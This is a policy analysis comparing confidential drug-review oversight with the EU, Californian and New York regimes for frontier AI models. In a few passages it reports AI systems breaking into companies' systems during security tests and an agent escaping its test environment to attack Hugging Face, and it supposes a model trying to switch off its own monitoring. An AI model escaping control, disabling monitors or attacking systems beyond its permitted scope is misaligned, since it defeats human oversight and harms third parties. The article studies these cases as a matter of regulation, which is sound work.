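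Virkkunen said that most of the staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That suits part of the job, but developers of the most advanced models must also assess risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, from manipulation, and from systems that escape human control. A specialist in network security can't easily tell whether a test of a model's knowledge of biological viruses is a good one. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps the Commission, but in the area where it already has the most expertise.

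The Commission announced 38 more staff for the office as its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, Financial Express reported, citing the Associated Press. If all 38 were in addition to the June figure, the office would have around 180 people. The new staff are to monitor companies of every size, from startups to OpenAI, so the safety unit may have gained far fewer than 38.

A direct comparison with the FDA is partly unfair because the agency's 5,153 full-time equivalents handle a large number of applications every year, advise on trials and watch the safety of drugs already on sale. Only a handful of developers make frontier models. If ten companies each released two major models a year, the safety unit's 40 people would amount to two per model. They could read a long report on each model, but they probably couldn't rerun many of the tests behind it. They would also have other duties.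 Developers also release models on their own schedule, without waiting ten months for a decision.

An office with few staff depends on what companies choose to tell it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests, and OpenAI disclosed a rogue attack by one of its agents. Commission officials said that both developers had told them before going public. The officials were still waiting for more information when they spoke to reporters, and one said that developers must do the monitoring themselves. They were probably right that nobody else could have watched those tests as they ran. But a regulator who learns of a problem only from the company that wrote the file can't do the job that the FDA's statisticians do.

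The British and American bodies are testing organisations, not regulators. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, began with £100 million of public money in 2023. By 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That was more than twice the number of people in the AI Office's safety unit, though neither figure measures expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024, a little more than the FDA charges for two drug applications.

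| Body | Staff | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's prescription drug programme | 5,153 full-time equivalents (fiscal 2025) | Mostly drug companies, through fees |
| AI Office | Over 140, including over 40 on AI safety (June 2026), with 38 more announced later | EU budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | British taxpayers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A much smaller team | US taxpayers |

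Developers pay no regular fee to any of the three. This avoids the bargaining over American drug fees, but it leaves the budgets to governments that may have other priorities, and government salaries are far below what the developers offer the same specialists. A levy could help, and the EU already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them under a different law, the Digital Services Act. American tobacco fees suggest that lawmakers can take money from an industry permanently without renegotiating the regulator's goals every five years. Unlike the drug fees, however, a levy on frontier developers would come from so few companies that the regulator could lose a large part of its income if one of them left the market or moved its business.

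The British and American AI institutes are publicly funded but not fully independent of developers, because they rely on voluntary access. An FDA reviewer can refuse to approve a drug until the company supplies missing data, but a government tester without legal powers has to stay on good terms with the developer, which can share less of its next model if it dislikes what the tester wrote about the last one.

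## Who checks a review conducted in confidence

If a regulator's staff are too few or too hurried to read a confidential file well, auditors, lawmakers and judges might still catch their mistakes, because they can see documents that the public can't. Defenders of confidentiality rely on these checks. The FDA's approval of aducanumab in June 2021 led to several official inquiries, which help show what such checks can and can't do.

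### Who may open the file

The US health department's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the department, oversees the FDA. According to Brian Bewley, once a senior lawyer in that office, it can demand any relevant information except communications covered by attorney-client privilege (Pink Sheet, *Beyond Aduhelm*). Its reviews normally end in recommendations, while its investigations can lead to civil or criminal penalties. GAO does similar work for Congress, reading agency records and interviewing officials. Congressional committees can also demand a company's internal papers, and the law against revealing trade secrets doesn't let the FDA withhold those secrets from Congress.

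The European Ombudsman can inspect an EU agency's documents, as it did with the anti-obesity drug reports that the EMA refused to release, but it can't force the agency to act. The European Court of Auditors checks the agencies' accounts every year and sometimes examines how they work. In 2012 it reviewed four of them, including the EMA and EFSA, and concluded that none handled conflicts of interest adequately. Judges can read a disputed document in private, but they rule only on the question the parties bring, usually whether the agency followed the law.

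### Aducanumab: the FDA's own review and the congressional inquiry

Public Citizen's December 2020 complaint about the FDA's closeness to Biogen drew on the company's press releases and presentations and the joint briefing document, all public. The FDA then reviewed its own conduct. Officials from its medical policy office read the available records, interviewed six staff members and finished their report on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval. They found nothing improper in the contacts before Biogen applied, though the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects". They also concluded that the FDA should not have used a joint document when its own offices disagreed so much.

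The FDA didn't publish that review. It became public in December 2022, when the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees released *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*. (Aduhelm was aducanumab's brand name.) The committees' staff spent 18 months on the inquiry and went through more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the two in the year before Biogen completed its application. Nobody knows the true number, because the FDA did not keep a clear record. One FDA reviewer said Biogen took the notes at the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency.

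The committees also found facts that no outsider could have learned from the published papers. The FDA's statisticians initially belonged to the working group, but they received no more invitations after they raised concerns in 2019. Neurology staff and Biogen worked on the joint document for at least a month before the statisticians saw it, and the statisticians then had two or three days to comment. In October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the agency had written into the company's part of the document, so the advisory committee read the FDA's words as Biogen's.

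For nine months the FDA considered aducanumab for ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit. On 7 April 2021 an internal council responded unfavourably, and three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it would use the accelerated route instead. It approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. Biogen's own staff doubted that the evidence supported such a broad label, but the company had "NO plan to push back", according to its papers. The FDA narrowed the label a month later.

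The public had known since November 2020 that the statisticians objected, and the inquiry showed how their colleagues had treated the objection. That is useful to know, because a regulator that sidelines its sceptics may do so again with another drug. But the report came too late to protect many patients from aducanumab. Several large hospitals had refused to give it, and Biogen earned only $3 million from it in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, limited coverage to people in approved studies. Hospitals and insurers made these decisions without the committees' 500,000 pages.

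The FDA replied that it had based the approval on its scientific evaluation of the data and had already started making changes in line with the committees' recommendations, Good Morning America reported. The committees compared the FDA's conduct with its own guidance but did not test the scientific claim, and an agency can break its procedures and still be right about a drug.

### Twenty-four drugs out of 278

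In July 2021 Janet Woodcock, by then the FDA's acting commissioner, asked the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) to investigate the agency's dealings with Biogen, according to Public Citizen's *Follow-up Letter to the HHS OIG* (2021). The office chose to review accelerated approvals more broadly. When it announced the work in *Review of the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, it said it would not judge whether the approvals were scientifically appropriate. It published its main results in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) in January 2025, three and a half years after the FDA approved Biogen's drug and the year after Biogen announced that it would stop selling it.

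The office examined 24 of the 278 drugs that had received accelerated approval by the end of 2021. It picked ten because people it interviewed had concerns about them, and drew the other 14 at random. The office itself had concerns about three of the 24: aducanumab; hydroxyprogesterone caproate (HPC), a drug to prevent premature birth; and eteplirsen, Sarepta's earlier Duchenne drug.

All three came from the ten drugs that HHS OIG picked on suspicion. None of the 14 random drugs raised similar concerns, which is reassuring, but 14 is a small sample. If one in ten of the remaining approvals had comparable faults, a random draw of 14 would miss all of them nearly a quarter of the time. The "3 of 24" finding therefore can't show how common the problem is.

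The eteplirsen case shows how one contested decision can affect later ones. The review team thought the drug raised dystrophin, the muscle protein that Duchenne patients lack, by too little to predict a benefit. Woodcock, who then headed the drug centre, overruled them, arguing partly that the company would otherwise lack the money to keep studying such drugs. The commissioner upheld the approval in 2016. The FDA later approved three similar drugs based on the same measure. A reviewer of one of them doubted that its effect was large enough but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Eight years after eteplirsen's approval, the trial meant to confirm that it helps patients had produced no evidence of benefit.

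The reviewers of HPC had thought the evidence was thin, but all of them eventually supported approval in 2011 on condition that the company ran another trial. That trial failed in 2019. The company contested the FDA's effort to withdraw the drug, which stayed on the market until April 2023.

Like any auditor who works from an agency's archive, HHS OIG also risked missing whatever officials hadn't written down. The official files on aducanumab recorded 13 meetings between the FDA and Biogen, five of them in the year when the congressional staff, who also had Biogen's records, found more than 40. (An appendix to the same report lists eight meetings in all.) Across the 24 drugs, HHS OIG identified 152 meetings, and for about a quarter of them the files contained only a mention, with neither minutes nor a summary.

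The office did not judge the science, so the procedural faults it found don't establish whether the FDA was wrong to treat the removal of amyloid as a promising sign. Later evidence partly supports the agency. Lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug that removes amyloid, received accelerated approval in January 2023, and a larger trial confirmed a clinical benefit the same year. This doesn't show that aducanumab works, since its own confirmatory trial ended early.

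One of HHS OIG's two recommendations was that the FDA define when its accelerated approval council, a group of senior officials from across the agency, must advise on an application, such as when reviewers disagree. The FDA refused, saying that leaders of other centres would waste time on unfamiliar drugs. It added that a centre director who advised on a drug might later be barred from deciding the company's appeal if the FDA tried to withdraw the drug. HHS OIG answered that three troubling drugs out of 24 would hardly overload the council. The FDA's point about appeals has some force, but the agency could have addressed this by keeping one centre director out of each discussion.

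The FDA agreed with the other recommendation, to document its meetings with companies properly, but said it had recently updated its procedures and needed to do nothing more.

Congress made the larger change. A law signed on 29 December 2022 lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also speeds up withdrawals and created the council. The congressional report came out at the same time, so it can't have prompted the law, though the controversy and the inquiry may have helped. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, from September 2022, was probably a more direct influence. It found that more than a third of the applications with unfinished trials had passed their original completion dates. The report made no recommendations, but it showed lawmakers the extent of a problem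 they could fix.

### Meetings before an application in Europe

European drug companies also talk to their regulator long before they apply. The EMA receives 500 to 600 requests a year for scientific advice, mostly on how to design studies. In July 2017 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry on her own initiative. She accepted that such advice can help patients but worried that it might influence the EMA's later decision on the same drug, or appear to.

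That September, two of her staff questioned five EMA officials for just under four hours, according to the European Ombudsman's *Report on the meeting with the European Medicines Agency*. They asked whether a "firewall" separated the people who advise a company from those who judge its application. The EMA replied that different departments handled advice and evaluation. That answer covers only the agency's own employees. Outside experts make most of the scientific judgments, and the committee that recommends approvals also appoints 24 members of the group that advises companies.

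The EMA publishes little about the advice itself. A monthly report describes each request in broad terms, and the assessment report on an approved drug records that the company received advice but omits its content. Outsiders can request the advice only after the assessment has ended. The Ombudsman's staff suggested a detailed log of these contacts for each drug, and the EMA said it would consider what more it could disclose. When the staff asked for statistics, the agency said producing them would take significant resources while it was preparing to leave London, and the Ombudsman agreed to use the agency's annual reports instead.

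After consulting the public, she decided that no further inquiries were justified and closed the case in July 2019, two years after opening it. In the headline of a later summary, her office said its own inquiry had strengthened the "transparency and objectivity" of the EMA's assessments (European Ombudsman's *Strategic inquiry into pre-submission activities organised by the European Medicines Agency*). The inquiry covered the general arrangements and didn't test whether early advice had swayed any particular approval, which was the worry that prompted it.

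### An audit of device recalls

An audit can also reveal work that a regulator isn't doing. For GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), auditors analysed the FDA's internal data on 3,934 recalls from fiscal 2020 to 2024 and interviewed FDA officials and ten outside groups. Manufacturers had started all the recalls voluntarily. The FDA can order a recall but has not done so since 1992.

Officials told the auditors they often lacked the staff to read manufacturers' progress reports or to visit hospitals and check that a recall had worked. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing it, but it missed that target in 74% of cases. Closing recalls of the most dangerous devices took an average of 263 business days. The auditors' access to staff mattered because outsiders could calculate some of the delays from public data but would struggle to discover that inspectors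 were skipping checks.

The audit began after two senators asked for an investigation in response to reports by ProPublica and other news organisations that Philips had received thousands of complaints about its breathing machines without telling the FDA. GAO's auditors could examine how the FDA handled what it knew, but they would not have found complaints that had never reached the agency, because those were in the company's files.

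### What became of the recommendations

| Inquiry | Recommendations to the FDA or its department | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's internal review, May 2021 | 4 | Still working on those about records and joint documents in August 2022 |
| House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, December 2022 | 3 | The FDA said it had started making changes |
| HHS OIG, January 2025 | 2 | One implemented and one closed without action, both in May 2026 |
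| GAO on device recalls, December 2025 | 2 | Both still open in May 2026 |

The department has carried out one of the four recommendations that HHS OIG and GAO track. That recommendation was on documenting meetings, and the FDA had said its existing changes were enough. GAO's two recommendations were only five months old in May 2026, so it is too early to count them as failures. The department has accepted the one on planning how many staff are needed for recalls. It is considering the other, on whether the FDA needs the power to impose changes on a manufacturer's recall plan.

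Even when an agency carries out a recommendation, the result may not last. In 2022 GAO recommended a strategic workforce plan for the whole FDA, and the agency produced one that ran to 2027. By early 2025 officials regarded it as obsolete, and a hiring freeze had stopped the recall office from filling three new posts. Inspectors general must list significant recommendations that agencies haven't carried out, as HHS OIG's *OIG's Top Unimplemented Recommendations* (2021) explains, but they can't compel anyone to act.

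These checks work best as a supplement to public access. In both American cases, outsiders noticed something first. Public Citizen found it in a published briefing document, and reporters found it in complaints about a machine. Official investigators then used their powers to find out more. A faulty review that gave outsiders no such clue would probably have gone unnoticed unless it came up in a random sample like HHS OIG's 14 drugs. Inspectors general could pick up more such reviews by drawing larger random samples. They could also hire statisticians to rerun the main analysis in each file, which none of these inquiries did.

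## What AI laws make developers hand over, and who may see it

An auditor can check a regulator's judgment only if the regulator holds a file. Lawmakers have just begun to require files on the most capable AI models. The EU's are the most detailed and go to officials. California relies more on what developers publish, and New York has largely followed California's approach.

### What the AI Office receives

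The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, information for companies that build products on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Only the training summary has to be public. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, supplies a standard form for the technical documentation that covers the model's design, training and energy use. Developers who sign the code keep the form for at least ten years and show it to the AI Office on request. The code only encourages them to publish it, according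 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that the most capable models could pose across the EU. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that doesn't sign the code can show in some other way that it meets these duties, but the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed.

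A signatory's main submission is the Model Report, where it argues that the model's risks are acceptable, lists the conditions under which that argument would fail, and explains how it decided to go ahead. The developer also gives the results of every relevant safety evaluation, describes how it ran and scored the tests, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires them. The developer normally has to update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

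The report is due by the day the model goes on sale, but a developer acting in good faith can send most of it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. Unlike the FDA, the AI Office does not approve products in advance, so millions of people may be using the model before the office finishes reading the report.

The office also gets only a small sample of the raw evidence. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose the developer ran a test 400 times to see whether the model would try to switch off its own monitoring, and the model tried in 20 of them. Five random transcripts would miss all 20 attempts about 77% of the time. The code also requires any transcript that matters for understanding a risk, but the developer decides which ones qualify. The office can ask for a larger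 random sample, and it probably should for a test like this one.

### Who may read it, and what the public gets

The European Union's *Article 78 Confidentiality* (2024) requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the AI Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. The Commission can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential.

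Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion makes sense for a copy of a model's source code, which could be stolen from a government server, but it is a poor rule for a Model Report. Turner and colleagues' antidepressant study was possible only because the FDA had kept its old reviews. If an AI regulator deletes its files, later researchers and auditors cannot compare them with what the developer told the public. Nor could anyone obtain the deleted files under EU access law, which covers only documents that an institution holds. Other EU rules on record-keeping may preserve some files, since Article 78 requires deletion only in line with the rest of the law.

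Under the code, the public sees at most a summary of a signatory's Model Report, published "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code doesn't settle who judges whether publication is necessary, so the developer decides first. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The developer can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards if published, and it doesn't have to show where it has done so. It can skip the summary for a model that meets the code's test for being as safe as an earlier one.

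Suppose a developer's summary claims that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests, while its Model Report puts the figure at 80%. The AI Office has both documents and could spot the contradiction, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models don't specifically ban misleading the public. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking its duties under the Act or for giving officials incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. These fines are aimed at what developers tell the Commission, however, and a reader with only the summary would have no reason to complain.

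The code gives outsiders one way to learn about a model without relying on the summary. Signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, though they can again skip this for a model that counts as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Signatories choose the evaluators using criteria they must publish.

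### Testing the developer's account

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information. If these aren't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the practical rules.

Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. It can also ask to inspect and change the system while it runs, and to have every level of access that the developer gives its own staff. It can make the developer switch off logging during the tests, because a developer that saw the test questions might train its next model to answer them well.

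When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep what they learn secret and follow the same deletion rule as the Commission. The regulation's articles on evaluations do not require the experts' findings to be published.

A developer facing a fine has far better access to the Commission's file than the public does. It receives the documents behind the Commission's preliminary findings, with secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file unredacted if they agree to keep it secret. The Commission can also make a company justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe every passage it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The AI Office therefore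 has a procedure for redacting an AI developer's papers passage by passage, much as the EMA does with trial reports, but it exists to give accused companies a fair hearing, and journalists can't use it.

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent AI developers requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on the 26th.) Some questions concerned how developers protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

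The requests went to more than 30 companies and followed the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The Commission did not name the recipients. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called them simple requests for information, said talks with the companies were continuing, and declined to confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*.

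Outsiders therefore know roughly what the Commission asked, but not which companies it asked or how they replied. Some discretion is reasonable at this stage, because a request can lead to a formal investigation or to nothing, and a company that has only received questions hasn't been accused of anything. The case for discretion is weaker for the training summaries, because the law requires companies to publish them and anyone could in principle work out which companies haven't.

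The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German technology site Heise. Until those environments work, the office will depend heavily on developers' own tests.

### California's public reports and private summaries

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report led to SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis from just before the bill passed, describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach". The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

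These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a developer changes its framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

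The law sets no standard for the tests. A developer has to explain whether and how it assesses its risks, so a company with weak tests can comply by describing them honestly. Readers can still use the descriptions to compare two companies if both give enough detail.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and justify removing it, as far as they can without revealing the protected information. They must also keep the original for five years. These disclosures are the law's best feature for outsiders. A reader who learns that a developer has cut the results of its tests for biological weapons risks knows what to ask about, while a European reader of a shortened Model Report may not know that anything is missing. But the original stays with the developer, so no official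 routinely checks the redactions as the EMA would.

A developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from models it uses only inside the company, normally every three months. According to the text in Counsel Stack, a legal database, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. That exemption also covers reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees who raise concerns.

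From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that anonymises and combines the details of the incidents it has reviewed. Combined figures can be informative when a regulator has thousands of cases, as the FDA does with device recalls. If two developers report one incident each, a report that omits anything that might identify them may contain little more than the number of incidents.

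### What California's lawmakers took out

An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but lawmakers moved these to the confidential channel to satisfy opponents. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and whistleblower protection for contractors. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers and a trivial amount for the biggest.

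The change on internal use matters because a developer may run a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The public would hear about a danger in that period only if the company or an employee disclosed it. Some secrecy may be justified, since an assessment might reveal how staff could get round the company's controls, but the redaction rule could have dealt with that, as it does for released models.

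Lawmakers also narrowed several types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Loss of control over a model now counts only if it leads to death or injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but no one was hurt, so the incident would not count as loss of control. It might count under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls. That heading applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the risk of catastrophe clearly rises, and lawyers could disagree about whether the incident qualifies. Under the EU code, a signatory must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

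| | EU, for signatories of the code | California, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of a released model | Full Model Report to the AI Office | Summary on the developer's website |
| Risks from use inside the company | Described in the Model Report, which is due when the model goes on sale | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
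| Explaining redactions to the public | Not required | Required |
| Ban on misleading the public about risks | No specific ban | Yes, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million |

The clearest advantage of California's law over the EU code is its ban on false statements. If a developer claimed that its safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests when its own tests showed 80%, the state's attorney general could sue. But the state doesn't hold the test results, so the attorney general would first have to find out, most likely from an employee's tip. This makes the whistleblower rules more important than they look. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, holds the evidence but has no rule aimed at false claims.

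### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee them and publish annual reports. Violations, including false statements, carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. A dedicated office could develop the expertise to question what developers send, which an emergency agency with many other duties may struggle to do.

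Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, which California dropped. An auditor could compare a developer's public claims with its internal results, which neither the public nor the state of California can routinely do. The value to outsiders would depend on how much of the audit they could read and who chose the auditor. Auditors hired by AI developers would face the same pressure to keep clients that Europe's notified bodies face with device makers.

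### The Commission's refusal to release X's risk report

If a journalist asked the AI Office for a Model Report, the closest precedent would be a dispute about X, formerly Twitter. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must write a yearly report assessing the dangers their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They send the report to the Commission and must publish it within three months after receiving the results of an independent audit, but they can redact confidential information.

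The Commission received X's first report in September 2023, and a journalist asked for it two weeks later. The Commission refused, opened an investigation into X that December, and confirmed its refusal in June 2024. It relied on the kind of general presumption of confidentiality that drug companies had wanted the EMA to apply. X published a redacted version in November 2024, on the last day the law allowed. The journalist objected that X had blacked out key parts.

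The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, which Teresa Anjinho issued in November 2025, explains when EU courts accept such a presumption. They have accepted it for files on mergers, state subsidies and fraud investigations, among others. In those areas the law gives outsiders no right to see the file and binds the Commission to secrecy, so releasing papers under the general access law would undermine those rules. The Commission argued that the same reasoning applies to its files on online platforms.

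Anjinho disagreed, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their risk reports whether or not the Commission is investigating them, so the reports can't be entirely secret. She recommended that the Commission examine the report passage by passage, including the parts X had redacted. The Commission refused again, and in May 2026 she closed the case with a finding of maladministration, set out in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026).

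The Commission's most surprising argument was that people who want to check how a platform handles its risks have only a private interest, like a defendant's interest in a court case. Anjinho replied that the public has an interest too, because these platforms can make identity theft and sexual violence easier. The Commission also worried that if X didn't answer a consultation, officials would have to decide for themselves what was sensitive. Anjinho pointed out that by this reasoning no document written by an outside party could be released, and that the access law requires the institution to make its own judgment. She is right on both points, and the EMA makes such judgments about drug companies' papers every week.

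The European Commission's concern that releasing reports early could discourage platforms from including certain information, which it had raised with the Ombudsman, is harder to dismiss. Anjinho answered that platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and face fines if they don't. Those rules stop a company from refusing to report, but they can't easily stop it from writing a vaguer report. Secrecy doesn't seem to guarantee candour either. An AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger companies were hesitating to share information, even though Article 78 already protected what developers sent (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The office couldn't yet fine anyone, which may explain more of the hesitation than fear of publicity does.

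The Commission had still not assessed X's report for release when she closed the case, more than two and a half years after the journalist's request.

### Would the same reasoning open a Model Report?

Only part of Anjinho's reasoning would apply to Model Reports. Its strongest argument was the legal duty to publish, and the AI Act has no such duty for Model Reports. The code calls for a summary only under certain conditions, and only from companies that have chosen to sign. Article 78 binds the Commission to secrecy, and the 2026 regulation lets only the accused developer see the file on a possible fine. The same two features led courts to accept the presumption for merger files, so a court would probably be more willing to accept it for a Model Report than for X's risk report, especially while the Commission was investigating the developer.

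The argument for blanket secrecy still has weak points. The office receives Model Reports routinely, usually before it suspects anyone of breaking the law. Much of what they contain probably also appears in the developer's system card, and a company can't claim that text on its own website is secret. The code allows a developer to deliver its Model Report through a publicly accessible link, so it does not require the whole report to be confidential. Anjinho also wrote that the rapid development of AI tools makes timely information about online risks more important, though she was writing about platforms.

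The Commission could still release parts of a report, because the Court of Justice's 2020 rulings let authorities choose whether to use the presumption. The AI Office could black out a developer's security details and its plans for the next six months, and release the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable. This work would take staff from a small safety unit, but the office receives far fewer reports than the EMA receives trial files.

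The glyphosate precedent is unlikely to help someone requesting a developer's technical documentation. It depended on a rule about emissions into the environment, which could at most apply to the energy figures in that documentation.

The courts may soon decide how freely the Commission can presume that documents are confidential. Its internal rules provide for that presumption in Digital Services Act procedures, and two challenges to those rules were before the EU's General Court when Anjinho made her recommendation. If the judges struck that provision down, the Commission would find it harder to defend a similar presumption for AI files.

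Someone has already used the access law to request documents from the AI Office. The request, made through AsktheEU, a website for requesting documents from EU institutions, sought papers on how the office had drafted the code of practice, including survey results and the tasks it had given to consultants. Those papers concern the office's own conduct, so a developer would have little basis for calling them trade secrets. A request for a Model Report would be a harder test of the law, and because of the deletion rule, it would need to be made while the office still has the report.

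## How far a frontier AI evaluation resembles a drug file

The EU handles a developer's Model Report roughly as the United States handles a drug dossier. Officials read the file in confidence, and the public gets a summary at best. That arrangement may work poorly for AI if the two kinds of file are too different. People have debated how similar they are for several years, usually as part of the larger question of whether AI needs its own FDA.

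### The argument about an FDA for AI

In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, told a congressional hearing that he would like to see an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell, both at Harvard, examined the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They call the FDA's system "approval regulation". The agency makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The testing and the veto reinforce each other. The maker of the heart tablet runs more trials than it would choose to, and runs them the way the agency wants, because it can't sell the tablet otherwise. It also wants to keep the reviewers' good opinion for the other drugs it is developing.

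They argue that this works because of several facts about medicine. The product is a particular molecule. The FDA knows who is testing it, because companies must register an experimental drug before studying it in American patients. Doctors know most of the ways a drug can do harm, and statisticians have long experience estimating risks such as liver damage. Selling an unapproved drug in secret is difficult, partly because insurers won't pay for it.

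In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell thought frontier AI met few of these conditions. They saw the biggest obstacles as the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and the lack of established warning signs of a catastrophe. But they pointed out that American drug law took decades to develop. Under the 1906 law, the government could act only against drugs already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Lighter rules for AI, such as duties to register models and report incidents, could teach regulators what a stricter system should test for. They accepted that this is a risky way to learn, because the worst outcomes might be hard to recover from.

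The idea returned in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, said the administration was considering letting companies release advanced models only after they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House soon played this down. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter essay responding to Hassett, argues against the idea, beginning with the example of beta blockers, a family of heart drugs. It says the FDA approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The essay cites estimates of thousands of deaths a year from such delays. It argues that officials get blamed when a drug harms people, but not when patients die waiting for one.

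Critics of mandatory approval for AI models think a drug regulator's caution would do more damage in AI, because a model has many harmless uses and a review would delay all of them. They argue that large companies could afford the lawyers and wait for approval, but startups and university laboratories could not. They also argue that because models produce language, requiring developers to get permission first might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. They prefer voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for people who defend computer networks.

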